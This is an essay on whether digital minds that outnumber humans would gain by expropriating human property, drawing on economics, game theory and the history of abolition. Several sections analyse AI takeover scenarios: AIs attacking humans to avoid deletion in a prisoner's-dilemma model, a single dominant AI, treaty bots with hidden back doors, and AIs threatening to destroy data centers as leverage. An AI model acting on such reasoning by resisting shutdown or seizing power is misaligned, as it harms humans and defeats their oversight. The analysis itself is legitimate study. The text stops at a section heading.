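# How a Digital Majority Could Take the Wealth and Safety of Biological Humans

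## Digital majorities, human owners and the meaning of expropriation

A digital mind runs on computer hardware and has goals of its own. It could be an artificial intelligence that engineers build from scratch, or an emulation, which is a computer model of a particular person's brain. A biological human is a person living in a human body. If digital minds came to outnumber biological humans and held most of the political or economic power, they would form a digital majority, and humans would depend on that majority for the laws, courts and police that protect their property. No digital majority has ever existed, but economists and philosophers have described in some detail what one might look like, and there are many historical cases of a stronger group taking a weaker group's property.

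Researchers disagree about what should count as a digital mind. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, define it as a computer system capable of subjective experience. They surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters, and the median respondent put the chance that such a system would exist at 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably contained too many people who already thought the subject important, so these estimates may be too high. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, sets consciousness aside and looks for observable traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn. That approach is more useful for questions of property, because a mind that wants land, and can vote, sue or bargain for it, competes with humans for it whether or not it feels anything.

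### Copying and speed

A new human worker takes nine months of pregnancy and about two decades of upbringing, whereas a digital mind is software that can be copied at once with everything the original knew. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, conclude that only hardware and the resources needed to supply it limit how many copies can exist. As long as a copy earns more than its chips and electricity cost, someone can profit by making another, so copying continues until competition pushes the wage down to that cost. Population changes that would take humans several centuries could then happen within a fraction of one human lifetime.

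Epoch AI, which researches trends in computing, noted in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that the number of AI chips can double in a year, while the human population cannot. It estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, doubling about every five and a half months, according to the Russian trade-press report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Much of the gain came from one unusually good generation of chips, and Epoch expects growth to slow. In *Economic impact of AI*, it estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models, or billions on leaner ones. These figures measure capacity for digital minds rather than how many exist, because most of today's agents carry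 out tasks for someone else and keep no goals of their own afterwards.

Shiller guesses that hundreds of millions of digital minds could exist by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though his uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He doubts that chips will limit the number. In his model, the limit is how many virtual friends, assistants and office workers people want. That seems right for minds that humans buy, but it would not hold for minds that cover their own costs and decide for themselves when to make copies.

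Digital minds are hard to count because one model on one cluster of chips might play a hundred virtual friends. Shiller counts each friend separately. In a country with one vote per head, the choice of counting method could decide elections.

Digital minds could also run fast. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human would experience 1,000 years, called subjective years, in one calendar year. Because computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds are likely to run thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) expects a typical emulation, or "em", to run at roughly 1,000 times human speed. An em would then live through a subjective year in under nine hours, and a thirty-year government bond would take 30,000 subjective years to mature.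 Near-term forecasts are more modest. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would be running about a million AI copies at 50 times human thinking speed, at which a subjective year lasts about a week.

Hanson estimates that doubling a mind's speed takes close to twice the hardware, up to speeds well beyond the human one. The same chips could therefore run a thousand minds at human speed or one mind at a thousand times that speed. A forecast of both huge numbers and huge speeds has to assume enough hardware for both.

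Em speed is a worry for human owners because political settlements could break down quickly in calendar time. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), argued that a small risk of conflict in each generation of ems adds up to a very high risk in each human generation. If a generation lasts 25 subjective years, ems at Hanson's speed pass through 1,000 generations while humans pass through one. A risk of 0.1% per em generation then compounds to about 63%. This calculation treats the risk in each em generation as independent, which probably overstates the total. Hanson expects ems to retire to slower speeds, and these retirees would have as much to fear from upheaval as humans do.

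### Living on property

Once a digital mind can do a job as well as a person, its running cost caps what anyone will pay a person to do it. If a digital mind can keep books for 20 cents an hour, a human bookkeeper can charge no more than that, which is too little to live on. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes this argument for the labour market as a whole.

Two centuries of machinery did not have this effect, and *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) uses hammers to explain why. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so accumulating tools makes tools cheaper and labour more valuable. That is why owners of capital have collected only 20 to 40 percent of income in rich countries, and workers the rest. When machines can also do the workers' part, capital can grow without running short of labour, and the owners' share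 of income climbs toward 100 percent. In every canonical model of automation that Trammell reviewed for Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, labour's share likewise falls toward zero with enough automation.

Some wages might survive, since people may keep paying for nurses or violinists because they are human. But the customers would mostly be other humans, so this work would mainly move money among humans and bring in little from the digital economy.

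Most humans would then be rentiers, people who live on income from property rather than work. Caplan uses the word for the humans in Hanson's scenario, where ems vastly outnumber humans but humans hold most of the wealth. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson said that all humans would have to retire quickly, though "collectively, humans are rich and get richer fast". But collective wealth can be unevenly held. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% held no shares in 2022. Hanson accepts that humans without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve.

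Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) are much more optimistic in *Life after work*, though they have an interest in the answer because they run a company that aims to automate all labour. Their model is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions above $5,700 a month. Humans would be like the citizens, and digital workers like the migrants. The comparison suits a period in which humans still run the government, as Qatar's citizens do, but under a digital majority the digital workers would write the pension law.

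### What humans might own

Human wealth would fall into a handful of kinds, and each faces its own dangers.

| Asset | What the owner gets | Main ways to lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | Use or rent of a fixed place | Property taxes, compulsory purchase, squatters' claims |
| Company shares | Part of the profits, often with a vote | Taxes on capital, laws on dormant holdings |
| Bonds and bank deposits | A fixed sum of money | Inflation, default, laws on unclaimed accounts |
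| Digital minds | Whatever those minds earn | A law that frees them |
| Claims on the state | A pension, a basic income or a public service | A vote to cut the payment or to split it among many more people |

Land is exposed to expropriation because its owners cannot move it to a friendlier country and a public register usually shows who they are. Many people would also own the wrong kind of real estate for an automated economy. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and Trammell and Patel argue that a cheap house would have almost no use in such an economy. Bare land might hold its value better, since robot factories and solar panels need space. The price of a median American house buys over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

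Automation should raise the value of shares, but small investors cannot buy shares in every firm. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now, and the fastest growth often happens before a firm lists on the stock market. A human with an ordinary retirement fund might miss that growth.

Digital minds would be property at first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that digital people will by default have no legally protected rights. It gives reasons for letting them hold property, make contracts and sue humans, but warns that some rights would make it easier for them to take over. A human fortune in owned minds would be worth a great deal, but it would become worthless if a legislature freed those minds.

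Claims on the state differ in how much control they give the holder. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the main proposals by this measure. A universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, gives citizens no control beyond their votes. A sovereign wealth fund gives the state a shareholder's control over companies on citizens' behalf. Under universal basic capital, each citizen owns shares and collects the dividends directly. For a human minority, control matters more than the size of the payment, because a basic income lasts only as long as the digital majority is willing to pay it.

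Some dangers threaten every type of asset. A swindler can trick an owner out of everything he has, a court-appointed guardian can take control of it, and an army can seize it. Rising food and energy prices reduce what every income can buy, even when the owner keeps legal title to all his assets.

### Taking and dilution

Expropriation means taking property by law, fraud or force, without the owner's free consent and without full compensation. Dilution means the human share of total wealth falls because other wealth grows faster, without anyone taking property from humans.

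Suppose humans own 100 units of wealth and digital minds own another 100. Later, humans own 1,000 and digital minds own 99,000. Dilution alone has reduced the human share from 50% to 1%. Human wealth has grown tenfold, and no one has taken any property from a human.

Now suppose the legislature transfers half of the human holdings to digital minds without compensation. Humans keep 500 units, five times what they started with, but they have still been expropriated. Expropriation depends on whether owners have less than they would have had if nobody had taken anything, so neither a falling share of total wealth nor a rising balance is enough to show whether it happened.

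Dilution on this scale could happen very quickly. Hanson thinks a robot economy might double every month. If digital wealth doubled every month and human wealth every three months, the human share of wealth would fall from half to 1% in about ten months. Hanson puts the present pace at one doubling in fifteen years, at which the ten doublings of digital wealth in that period would take 150 years. Caplan denies that the world economy will ever double in even a single year, because there are too many political, economic and technological bottlenecks.

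Human wealth could grow more slowly than the economy even if asset values rise about as fast, as Hanson expects. An owner who held a share of every asset and reinvested all his returns would keep his share of total wealth, but humans have to spend some of their returns on food. They also own houses in places that the new economy may not need, and most of them can't buy the best private investments. A digital mind that needs only electricity and hardware can save more of what it earns, and in Trammell and Patel's analysis the persistent savers end up with nearly all the wealth.

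Shulman and Bostrom imagine diluting humans' share to 0.01% of all resources, with the rest going to "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. They suggest that ordinary humans might find this more than 90% as good as keeping everything, since the total would be so enormous. The argument works for goods that factories can multiply, but less well for coastline, political influence and, in a bad year, perhaps food and power. For those, a human whose wealth has grown tenfold must bid against minds whose wealth has grown 990-fold. The tenfold increase in the example is a gain only if the human can buy more with the money.

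The definition of expropriation is also imprecise. Read literally, it covers part of every redistributive tax, since taxpayers cannot refuse and many get back less than they pay. Few people would call a normal income tax expropriation, and the clearer cases are taxes that fall on one group and pay for another. Inflation is also hard to classify, because the lender receives every dollar the contract promised but those dollars buy less. It comes close to expropriation when the borrower is the government that prints the money. A price increase caused by richer buyers bidding honestly is not expropriation on any reading, even if people die as a result.

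### Four conditions

The history of expropriation is a useful guide to a digital majority only if there are many digital minds with separate interests. A single system that controlled everything could take a farmer's field without a tax law or court order, and it would have no neighbours who might fear losing their own fields. Hanson's ems would be copies of fewer than a thousand people, but they would have separate interests because they would belong to rival clans that negotiate the rules for disputes between them.

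Humans and digital minds must also share a legal order that still recognizes deeds, debts and shares. Hanson thinks this is more likely with ems than with machines designed from scratch, because ems could fit into existing human jobs, firms and nations.

For a digital majority itself to expropriate humans, the digital minds must have goals of their own. Caplan treats this as decisive. He thinks humans will stay in charge of politics and business if AIs have the psychology of robots, but he expects human-like ems to do terrible things to the first humans who meet them. If digital minds only carried out their owners' wishes, small owners would still be exposed, but to richer humans with more machines. Digital minds with their own goals also need not be hostile. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds who want to uphold protections for humans.

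Finally, expropriation requires that humans be unable to win a fight. If they could win one, the threat of it would protect their property and the majority would have to bargain. Trammell and Ho describe a scheme that would give humans back some of this power, in which each citizen owns real equipment and holds a switch that can shut it down or destroy it. They admit that the idea might sound cartoonish. Without a scheme like this, human owners would need the majority to show restraint, and how far they could rely on that would depend on whether the majority would gain by taking their property.

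## Would a digital majority gain by taking human property?

If a digital majority took everything humans own, it would gain their land, shares and power plants. But other owners would then have reason to worry about their own property, and they might invest less, hide what they had or charge more to lend. Any loss to the majority from these reactions is the precedent cost of the taking. Most arguments that humans could live safely among much stronger digital minds rest on this cost or on the profit the two groups could make by trading.

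### Trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make an argument based on trade. They start from current law, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it. The company can retrain or delete the AI at any time, and the authorities would help the company if the AI resisted. An AI with its own goals therefore has reason to disable humans before they shut it down, and humans who foresee this have reason to act first.

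Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game between two players, humans and AIs. Each side can either attack, which means trying to permanently disable the other, or leave the other alone. The payoffs are in arbitrary units.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

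The AIs do better by attacking, whether or not humans attack. If humans attack, attacking gets the AIs 1,000 instead of 0, and if humans hold back, it gets them 5,000 instead of 3,000. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each, when peace would have given them 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It depends only on the order of the payoffs, which follows from assuming that a winner takes the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, and that attacking is better than waiting to be attacked.

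A peace treaty would not help, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. A legal ban on deleting AIs would not reliably help either. In Salib and Goldstein's example, such a ban raises what AIs get for obeying exploitative owners from 0 to 1,500, which beats the 1,000 they would get by rebelling, and it leaves the owners with 3,500. But a small change in the numbers undoes this. If a lone attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, owners would have to give up more than 1,000 to prevent a rebellion, and they would end up with less than the 3,000 they get by leaving the AIs alone. The ban fails because it takes from one side whatever it gives the other. A law that protected idle humans under a digital majority would have the same weakness.

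Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal against either side. In the model, each trade gives both sides 3 units, and a side that cheats and is taken to court keeps only 2. An attack gains 5,000 units but happens only once, while trade can go on indefinitely. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001 units, more than it would have gained by attacking.

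This calculation leaves out discounting, the lower value people place on later income. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more rounds of trade, but that holds only for patient players. An endless run of 3 units per round is worth more than 5,000 today only if the players discount each round by less than 0.06%. That limit is about 20% a year if a round takes a day, and about 0.7% a year if it takes a month.

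The model also covers only AIs of moderate power, which could do great damage but might lose a war. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an episode of his podcast AXRP, Filan asked about the case in which one side knows it would win. Salib agreed that this case is not a prisoner's dilemma, because the stronger side prefers war to peace. A digital majority would be in that position, so only the value of trading with humans could restrain it.

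Salib and Goldstein think trade with humans could stay valuable for a long time because of comparative advantage. A mind that could earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs would lose money by sweeping floors, even if it swept better than any human, so it would pay a human to sweep. But a simpler digital mind could also do the sweeping, and its running cost would cap the human's wage. Some trade in human labour might survive on those terms, but a digital majority wouldn't lose much by ending it.

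Humans who live off property would have even less to offer. Killing a worker ends the work, but if a landlord is killed, the land is still there and the tenant no longer owes rent. The argument from trade is therefore weaker for owners than for workers, and under a digital majority most humans would be owners.

Trade gives digital minds a reason to keep courts. Filan asked whether reputation could sustain an economy without them, and Salib answered that this tends to work in small, tight communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly. Larger economies need law that binds strangers. But a digital majority could keep its own courts and close them to humans, unless digital minds took that as a sign that they might one day be shut out too.

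### Fear of being next

Hanson's argument works even if humans produce nothing. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he asked why nobody kills retirees, who cost the rest of society money and are too weak to defend themselves against everyone else. One answer is that organizing an attack on any group is expensive, so it is worthwhile only if the victims own enough to cover the cost. The other is that a second attack would be easier to organize than the first, so everyone outside the first group of victims would have more to fear. Hanson had already made this point in a 1994 essay about uploads (emulations), where he wrote that if short people killed all the tall people tonight, blond people might be next week's victims.

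Hanson also thinks it matters how closely groups live together. People who work and trade with everyone else would hear about a plan to rob them early, and could retaliate or suggest a different victim. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations or slaves and their masters. He therefore advised against banishing uploads to space or taxing them especially heavily. But fast digital minds might live apart from humans without being banished. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would wait almost 17 subjective hours for a human who took a minute to answer a question, so close friendships with humans would be hard to keep up.

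In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares humans in a world of far more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they should look for a place that respects their property, and they needn't care much whether the locals share their values. Hanson allows for one exception, which is that newcomers in a democracy might vote to overturn the law under which the older residents prosper.

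Comparing biological humans to retirees makes the humans look safer than they would be. Most workers expect to retire, many have retired parents, and retirees vote in large numbers. No digital mind will ever become a biological human, so a law that took property only from biological humans would not threaten digital minds' own future the way a law against retirees threatens today's workers.

Barnett's partial answer is that AIs would also age, as newer models overtook them, and that an AI expecting to become obsolete would not want a norm that lets the strong rob the obsolete. Similarly, if a government announced that it would take the savings of everyone over 90, younger people would expect to lose theirs later. A critic objected that a selfish AI would ignore the norm, since its own theft would barely affect what others did. Barnett replied that ordinary laws deal with individual thieves,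 and that robbing a whole class of people requires a collective decision.

Assadi develops the same idea at greater length in *The case for AI property rights*. He works at Mechanize, the company Barnett helped to found, which sells training environments to AI laboratories, so he also has a stake in the answer. He proposes that AIs with lasting goals should be able to earn wages and own property. They would then have something to lose if the legal system collapsed, so they would want to preserve it even if they had no use for human labour.

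Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they could easily win the war that followed. Assadi thinks they don't do this partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mainly because every other American would wonder whose property would be taken next, and the economy would suffer.

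Assadi cites War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, as evidence that such fears do damage. The Bolsheviks seized industry without compensation, requisitioned crops from peasants and banned private trade. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he told Filan that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest fell by 40%, urban wages fell by about two-thirds, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. He did not give a source for these figures. Lenin abandoned the policy within a few years.

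War Communism is weak evidence about a digital majority. Russia was coming out of one war and fighting another, so the seizures can't explain the whole collapse. The Bolsheviks also took from the people who ran the factories and grew the food, whereas humans under a digital majority might do neither. Taking property from owners who do little work may not badly damage the economy. Japan's land reform after the Second World War forced landlords to sell most of their rented-out land for payments that inflation soon made almost worthless, and Japan then became one of the world's fastest-growing economies.

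Assadi also cites Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who at first supported Hitler but turned against the regime once it went after Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. Assadi concludes from his story that people protect themselves by defending the rights of others. But Niemöller wrote his famous lines because he and many others had not learned this in time. The example shows that a majority can go along with persecution for years while most of its members feel safe, though digital minds might reason better than Germans did in the 1930s.

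### How much fear would it take?

The less humans own, the smaller the loss from the precedent needed to deter a digital majority from taking it. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a simple model shows the relationship. Let *s* be the human share of all wealth, and suppose that taking it cuts the value of everyone else's property by a fraction *d*. The majority owns the remaining 1 − *s*, so it gains *s* and loses *d*(1 − *s*). It comes out ahead only if *s* is greater than *d*(1 − *s*), or equivalently if *s*/(1 − *s*) is greater than *d*.

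| Human share of wealth (*s*) | Taking pays if *d* is below | The same, if the seized property also loses value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.01% | 1% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |

If humans own 0.01% of all property, the share that Shulman and Bostrom imagine leaving to them, the majority would lose by taking it if the resulting fear reduced the value of other property by more than about one part in ten thousand. If humans own 10%, the majority would lose only if fear destroyed more than about a ninth of the value of its property. If they own 50%, the majority would gain unless taking made the rest of the world's property worthless.

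The last column is probably more realistic, because the new owners of seized land would have the same fears as everyone else. The majority then owns everything, but the total has shrunk by *d*, so the majority gains only if *d* is smaller than *s*. For example, Americans own well over $100 trillion, so Alaska's share is below 1%. The other states would therefore lose by seizing Alaska if the value of all American property fell by even 1%.

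War Communism lasted about three years. At an interest rate of 5%, an asset that pays a steady income forever is worth 20 years of that income, so losing 80% of the income for three years costs 2.4 years' worth, or 12% of the asset's value. On that basis, taking property would have paid only if the victims owned more than about 11% of all wealth. If the 80% loss had been permanent, the threshold would have been 44%. For digital minds running at 100 times human speed, a three-year slump would last 300 subjective years, though a fast economy might also recover sooner.

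Dilution seems to make humans safer in this model, because the majority would gain little by robbing a group that owns 1% of everything. But the precedent cost might also shrink as the human share shrinks. If robbing a group with half as much wealth caused half as much alarm, *s* and *d* would fall together and dilution would not make humans any safer.

The legal form of the taking also affects *d*. A decree seizing all human property would frighten every owner, but a slightly higher land tax would frighten few, because legislatures already raise taxes. The majority can keep *d* low if it can present a taking as ordinary law or limit it to property that few digital minds hold. *d* would be higher if humans and digital minds held shares in the same companies and lent to each other. For example, a digital bank with thousands of mortgages on human houses would lose money if the state took the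 houses.

The model also treats the majority as one owner, although its members' interests can conflict. Suppose humans own 1% of all wealth, and a faction of digital minds that owns 5% can take all the human property for itself. The faction gains 1% of total wealth and loses only *d* times its 5%, so it profits whenever *d* is below 20%. The majority as a whole would lose if *d* were above about 1%. When *d* is between those values, the faction has reason to rob humans even though the other digital minds have reason to stop it.

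Poor digital minds would be the most tempted to take human property. If copying drives wages down to the cost of chips and electricity, most copies may own almost nothing and so have little property of their own to lose. They could still lose their jobs if employers stopped investing, and Assadi makes a similar point about AIs that worry about the people they employ or trade with. But in a country with one vote per copy, voters with no savings might much prefer taking human wealth to keeping a healthy capital market.

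### Who would be next?

Filan thinks that digital minds could rob humans without feeling threatened. In his scenario, humans produce nothing and AIs do all the work that matters. The AIs could then exclude only those who do nothing useful, so a working AI would have no reason to see itself as the next victim. A New Yorker can imagine changing places with an Alaskan because they are somewhat alike, but a working AI and an idle human have much less in common.

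Assadi answers by imagining three ranks of AI: A-types are the weakest, B-types are in the middle, and C-types are the strongest. The A-types do useful work today, but they expect better models to replace them, and by then they will have saved up property. If the rule is that useless owners may be robbed, others could take the A-types' savings once they are replaced, so they have reason to oppose it. He adds that an AI that plans to retire would also dislike the rule, though he says he has no idea whether AIs will want to retire.

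This reply depends on AI progress continuing for a long time. Filan can imagine the best AIs eventually becoming as good as physics allows, after which they could never become obsolete. Assadi thinks that point is very far off, and that changing fashions and ways of running companies could make old AIs obsolete even without technical progress. An old AI might also be able to avoid obsolescence by upgrading itself, whereas a human office worker can't install a better brain. Assadi accepts this and asks why humans couldn't upgrade themselves too, perhaps as emulations. Filan suspects that this would be harder, because engineers can design an AI to be easy to upgrade, and nobody designed the human brain for upgrades.

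Assadi argues that even AIs that can never become obsolete might hold back from robbing humans because they need the other AIs. In Filan's example, the top AIs are 60% of the workforce, weaker AIs are 40%, and humans do no work. If the top AIs robbed humans, the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher wages in case they were next, so the top AIs would lose money even if they never robbed the weaker ones. Filan replies that the top AIs could also take the weaker AIs' computers and run more copies of themselves on them, whereas Americans who conquered Alaska could not have filled it with copies of themselves. Assadi answers that computers are much easier to destroy than land, so weaker AIs could threaten to blow up their own data centers. He also expects small, cheap models to remain useful for simple jobs, so the top AIs would end up having to build new ones.

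Human behaviour toward animals should make us doubt that the fear of being next is very strong. Filan points out that people kill pigs although they could worry that AIs will one day treat humans the same way. Assadi replies that animals don't respect each other's right to life, so a norm against killing them would not be mutual, and that ants can't understand the idea of a trade. Humans can understand trade and do respect property, so they could at least reciprocate. That is a real difference, but fear of setting a bad example doesn't seem to have much effect even on people who have thought about stronger minds. Most people haven't, as Assadi says, but people who work on AI risk have, and Filan believes that most of them still eat meat.

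Whether a digital majority would gain from taking human property depends a lot on how sharply humans can be distinguished from digital minds. If digital minds are mostly emulations, some of them will remember human childhoods and have human children, and a law taking biological humans' property would rob their families. If they are mostly AIs built from scratch, the two groups will be easy to tell apart, and a digital legislator could much more easily tell voters that only humans would lose property. An old AI would still have to believe that newer AIs wouldn't take its property next.

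### Agreement without a shared norm

Property rights help owners who can't be sure what other owners will do. In Assadi's account, people respect existing property because each expects the others to, and no one can easily get everybody to agree on a different rule. He considers three rules digital minds might settle on instead, under which property would belong to a single AI, to the AIs best at coordinating, or to all AIs and no humans.

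A single dominant AI is the most dangerous case, because there would be no other owners to frighten and *d* would be zero. Assadi thinks this could happen only if one AI pulled far ahead of the rest of the world very quickly, by improving its own software faster and faster. Progress would accelerate like this if software efficiency doubled more than once each time total research effort doubled. He thinks there is perhaps an even chance that recent AI research has met that condition. But during such a burst the supply of chips would be fixed and AIs would have to produce their own training data, so he puts the chance of an explosion in software progress at 5 to 10%.

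In another estimate, which happens to have the same range, Assadi told Filan that the chance of human extinction, slavery or something similar is 5 to 10% if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He said a large part of that risk comes from the single dominant AI, so he must think it unlikely that a society of many AIs would agree to destroy or enslave humans. Someone less convinced that the fear of being next would restrain those AIs would put the risk higher.

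The 5 to 10% estimate also covers only disasters much worse than losing money, so it would not include a human who lost half his savings to a new tax. Assadi expects wars and revolutions to continue, and some people to lose their property in them. He thinks a few seizures of property in history made economic sense for the people who carried them out, and he told Filan that if humans fought a war with AIs, the humans might end up like the Cherokee, with less than they were owed.

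Digital minds that are very good at making agreements would also need the norm less. Assadi gives two reasons why even perfectly rational groups fail to reach deals. Each side knows things about its own strength that it can't prove without giving away an advantage, and neither can guarantee that it will keep its word later. Some writers expect AIs to solve both problems by showing each other their source code, but neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so the code might not reveal much.

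Assadi is more interested in treaty bots, which are AIs that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. If digital minds could build one that reliably protected all digital property, they could rob humans without frightening each other, because no one would have to guess what the others would do next. But one party might hide a back door in the bot, and weaker parties might be unable to check it. Assadi therefore doubts that the technology will eliminate coordination problems, and as long as AIs judge each other partly by past behaviour, robbing humans would count against the robbers.

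But even an imperfect treaty bot could put humans in danger if it calmed other owners enough to bring *d* below the threshold in the table. If the bot left digital minds with enough doubt to cut the value of their property by a twentieth, they would gain by robbing humans who owned 10% of all wealth, but not humans who owned 0.01%.

Filan suggests that accurate simulations could also work this way, since a mind might simulate its partners before making a deal with them. Assadi agrees this would be useful, because anyone starting a business would like to test a thousand times whether their partner will defraud them. If emulations are possible, digital minds could simulate humans too, and humans might be able to join some of these deals.

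Digital minds would not necessarily rob everyone who couldn't join in. Assadi compares the situation to a man selling ice cream on the beach, who understands little of how Amazon is organized but doesn't have his cart taken by it. He only needs to understand enough of the law to own a cart and sell ice cream, and he and Amazon have always been under the same legal system. Assadi thinks the worst cases in history involved groups with no shared legal system, such as the British settlers and the native people of Tasmania. He therefore expects humans to be safer if AIs become powerful slowly and enter the existing property system while they still need humans. The comparison is less reassuring if the law can change, because a digital majority, unlike Amazon, would vote on it.

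### Upheavals on digital timescales

Even if a digital majority would usually lose by taking human property, some of its members may try. Filan suggests a case in which each powerful AI has a 0.5% chance of trying to seize human property because of a small mistake or an odd value. If the chances are independent, 100 such AIs give a 39% chance that at least one tries, and about 140 make it more likely than not. Once one has succeeded, the others have less reason to hold back. Assadi finds this somewhat worrying and hopes that AIs would police each other, as people do with thieves.

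Bostrom and Shulman, like Caplan, worry that such upheavals would come quickly in calendar time. Suppose a society has, on average, one major expropriation per century of its own time. If it runs at human speed, a human has a 61% chance of getting through 50 years without one. If it runs at 100 times human speed, a century of its time passes in one calendar year, so a human would face about 50 expropriations in 50 years and have practically no chance of avoiding them all.

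For a human to have a 90% chance of 50 safe years, expropriations could happen only about once every 475 calendar years on average. For a digital society running at 100 times human speed, that is once every 47,500 subjective years. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and no human legal system has lasted anywhere near 47,500 years. At Hanson's typical speed of 1,000 times, the digital society would have to average 475,000 subjective years between expropriations.

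Politics might speed up less than thought does, because factories, harvests and armies are limited by physical processes, and an upheaval that depends on them could still take months to organize. Digital minds might also rob each other more often than they rob humans. But these effects would have to be very large to keep humans safe. If only a tenth of the speed-up reached politics, or if humans were the victims in one expropriation out of ten, humans would still face one every ten years on average, and their chance of going 50 years without one would be under 1%.

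Humans would also find it harder to recover from expropriation than people have in the past. A family that lost its land in a revolution could usually work and save again, but a human who can't earn a living wage could not, so one complete expropriation might ruin him for life. Humans would need a guarantee that held for far longer than any constitution has lasted, and the best candidate may be a treaty bot built to protect them. They would have to negotiate for it while they still had something that digital minds wanted, and be able to check that it worked as intended. Assadi's doubt about whether weaker parties could inspect such a machine applies most strongly to humans.

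## Freeing owned digital minds: the abolition of slavery as a precedent

Digital minds might be the most valuable property humans own in a digital economy, and humans could lose them before a digital majority held any power. The Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* points out that AI systems today have no right to refuse work or to keep what they earn. The law has to treat a digital mind as a person before it can vote or hold land, and no modern legal system lets people own a person who can work and bargain for himself. Assadi told Filan that once AIs had property rights, humans could still own land, data, computing power and companies, but no longer AIs, just as "nobody owns slaves anymore".

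Legal personhood doesn't always end ownership. A company is a legal person that can own property and sue, and its shareholders own it. A legislature could give digital minds the same status and let humans hold shares in them. Human ownership ends only when a mind can refuse work and keep the wages it earns.

Human voters might grant those rights themselves. The British Parliament of 1833 and the American Congress of 1865 both voted to abolish slavery, though enslaved people had no vote in either. Humans might free digital minds out of sympathy, or because they accept Salib and Goldstein's argument that AIs with rights would be less likely to attack. Owners fared differently after abolition in different countries.

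### Britain paid the owners

Parliament set aside £20 million for slaveholders in 1833. According to HM Treasury's *Freedom of Information Act 2000* letter (2018), that was about 40% of the government's annual spending. The *Slavery Abolition Act, 1833*, in the Irish Statute Book, offers the money to those "entitled to the Services of the Slaves", as compensation for losing those services. The enslaved people received nothing, and most had to go on working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

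The British government made more than 40,000 awards to slave owners in the Caribbean, Mauritius and the Cape of Good Hope, according to Wikiwand's *Slave Compensation Act 1837*, so the average award was at most £500. The National Archives' *1833 abolition of slavery act and compensation claims* describes registers listing the claimants, their agents' signatures and the value of each payment. Compensation on this scale needs a reliable record of who owned what, and for AI companies the share register would provide one.

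The government borrowed the money and later rolled the debt into other bonds. It redeemed the last of these, the 4% Consolidated Loan, on 1 February 2015. The Treasury attributes the long delay to the type of bond, which had no compulsory repayment date, rather than the size of the sum. Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* cautions that some of the original loan may have been repaid earlier. The Treasury tweeted that living British citizens had helped pay to end the slave trade, although their taxes had gone towards compensating slaveholders. Caribbean leaders condemned the tweet, as AAIHS's *British Culpability in the Trading and Enslavement of Africans* recounts, and the Treasury deleted it.

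### The United States paid almost nothing

In 1860, enslaved people made up about half of wealth in the American South, although only 21% of white households owned any. Their market value was $2.7 billion, more than half of the country's annual GDP, according to *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, a working paper by Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2019). Emancipation reduced that value to zero, and only owners in the District of Columbia received compensation.

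Moderate abolitionists proposed compensating slaveholders many times before the Civil War, but the slaveholders refused, perhaps to hold out for a better offer. Slave prices more than doubled during the 1850s and peaked in the summer of 1860, so owners had little warning from the market. Some traders thought there would be no war, some thought the South would win one, and others expected the North to pay owners for the people it freed if it won. Shares in AI companies could also keep rising until shortly before digital minds were freed if investors expected a buyout.

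The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, ended former slaveholders' hopes of compensation. Section 4 voids "any claim for the loss or emancipation of any slave", along with the Confederacy's debts, but forbids questioning the validity of the United States' own public debt. People who had lent money to the Union therefore had little reason to think their claims would be voided next. A digital majority could likewise free owned minds without compensation while guaranteeing other property, which would limit fears of further seizures. Few digital minds would own other minds, and most would gain from a ban on owning them.

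### How the slaveholding families fared

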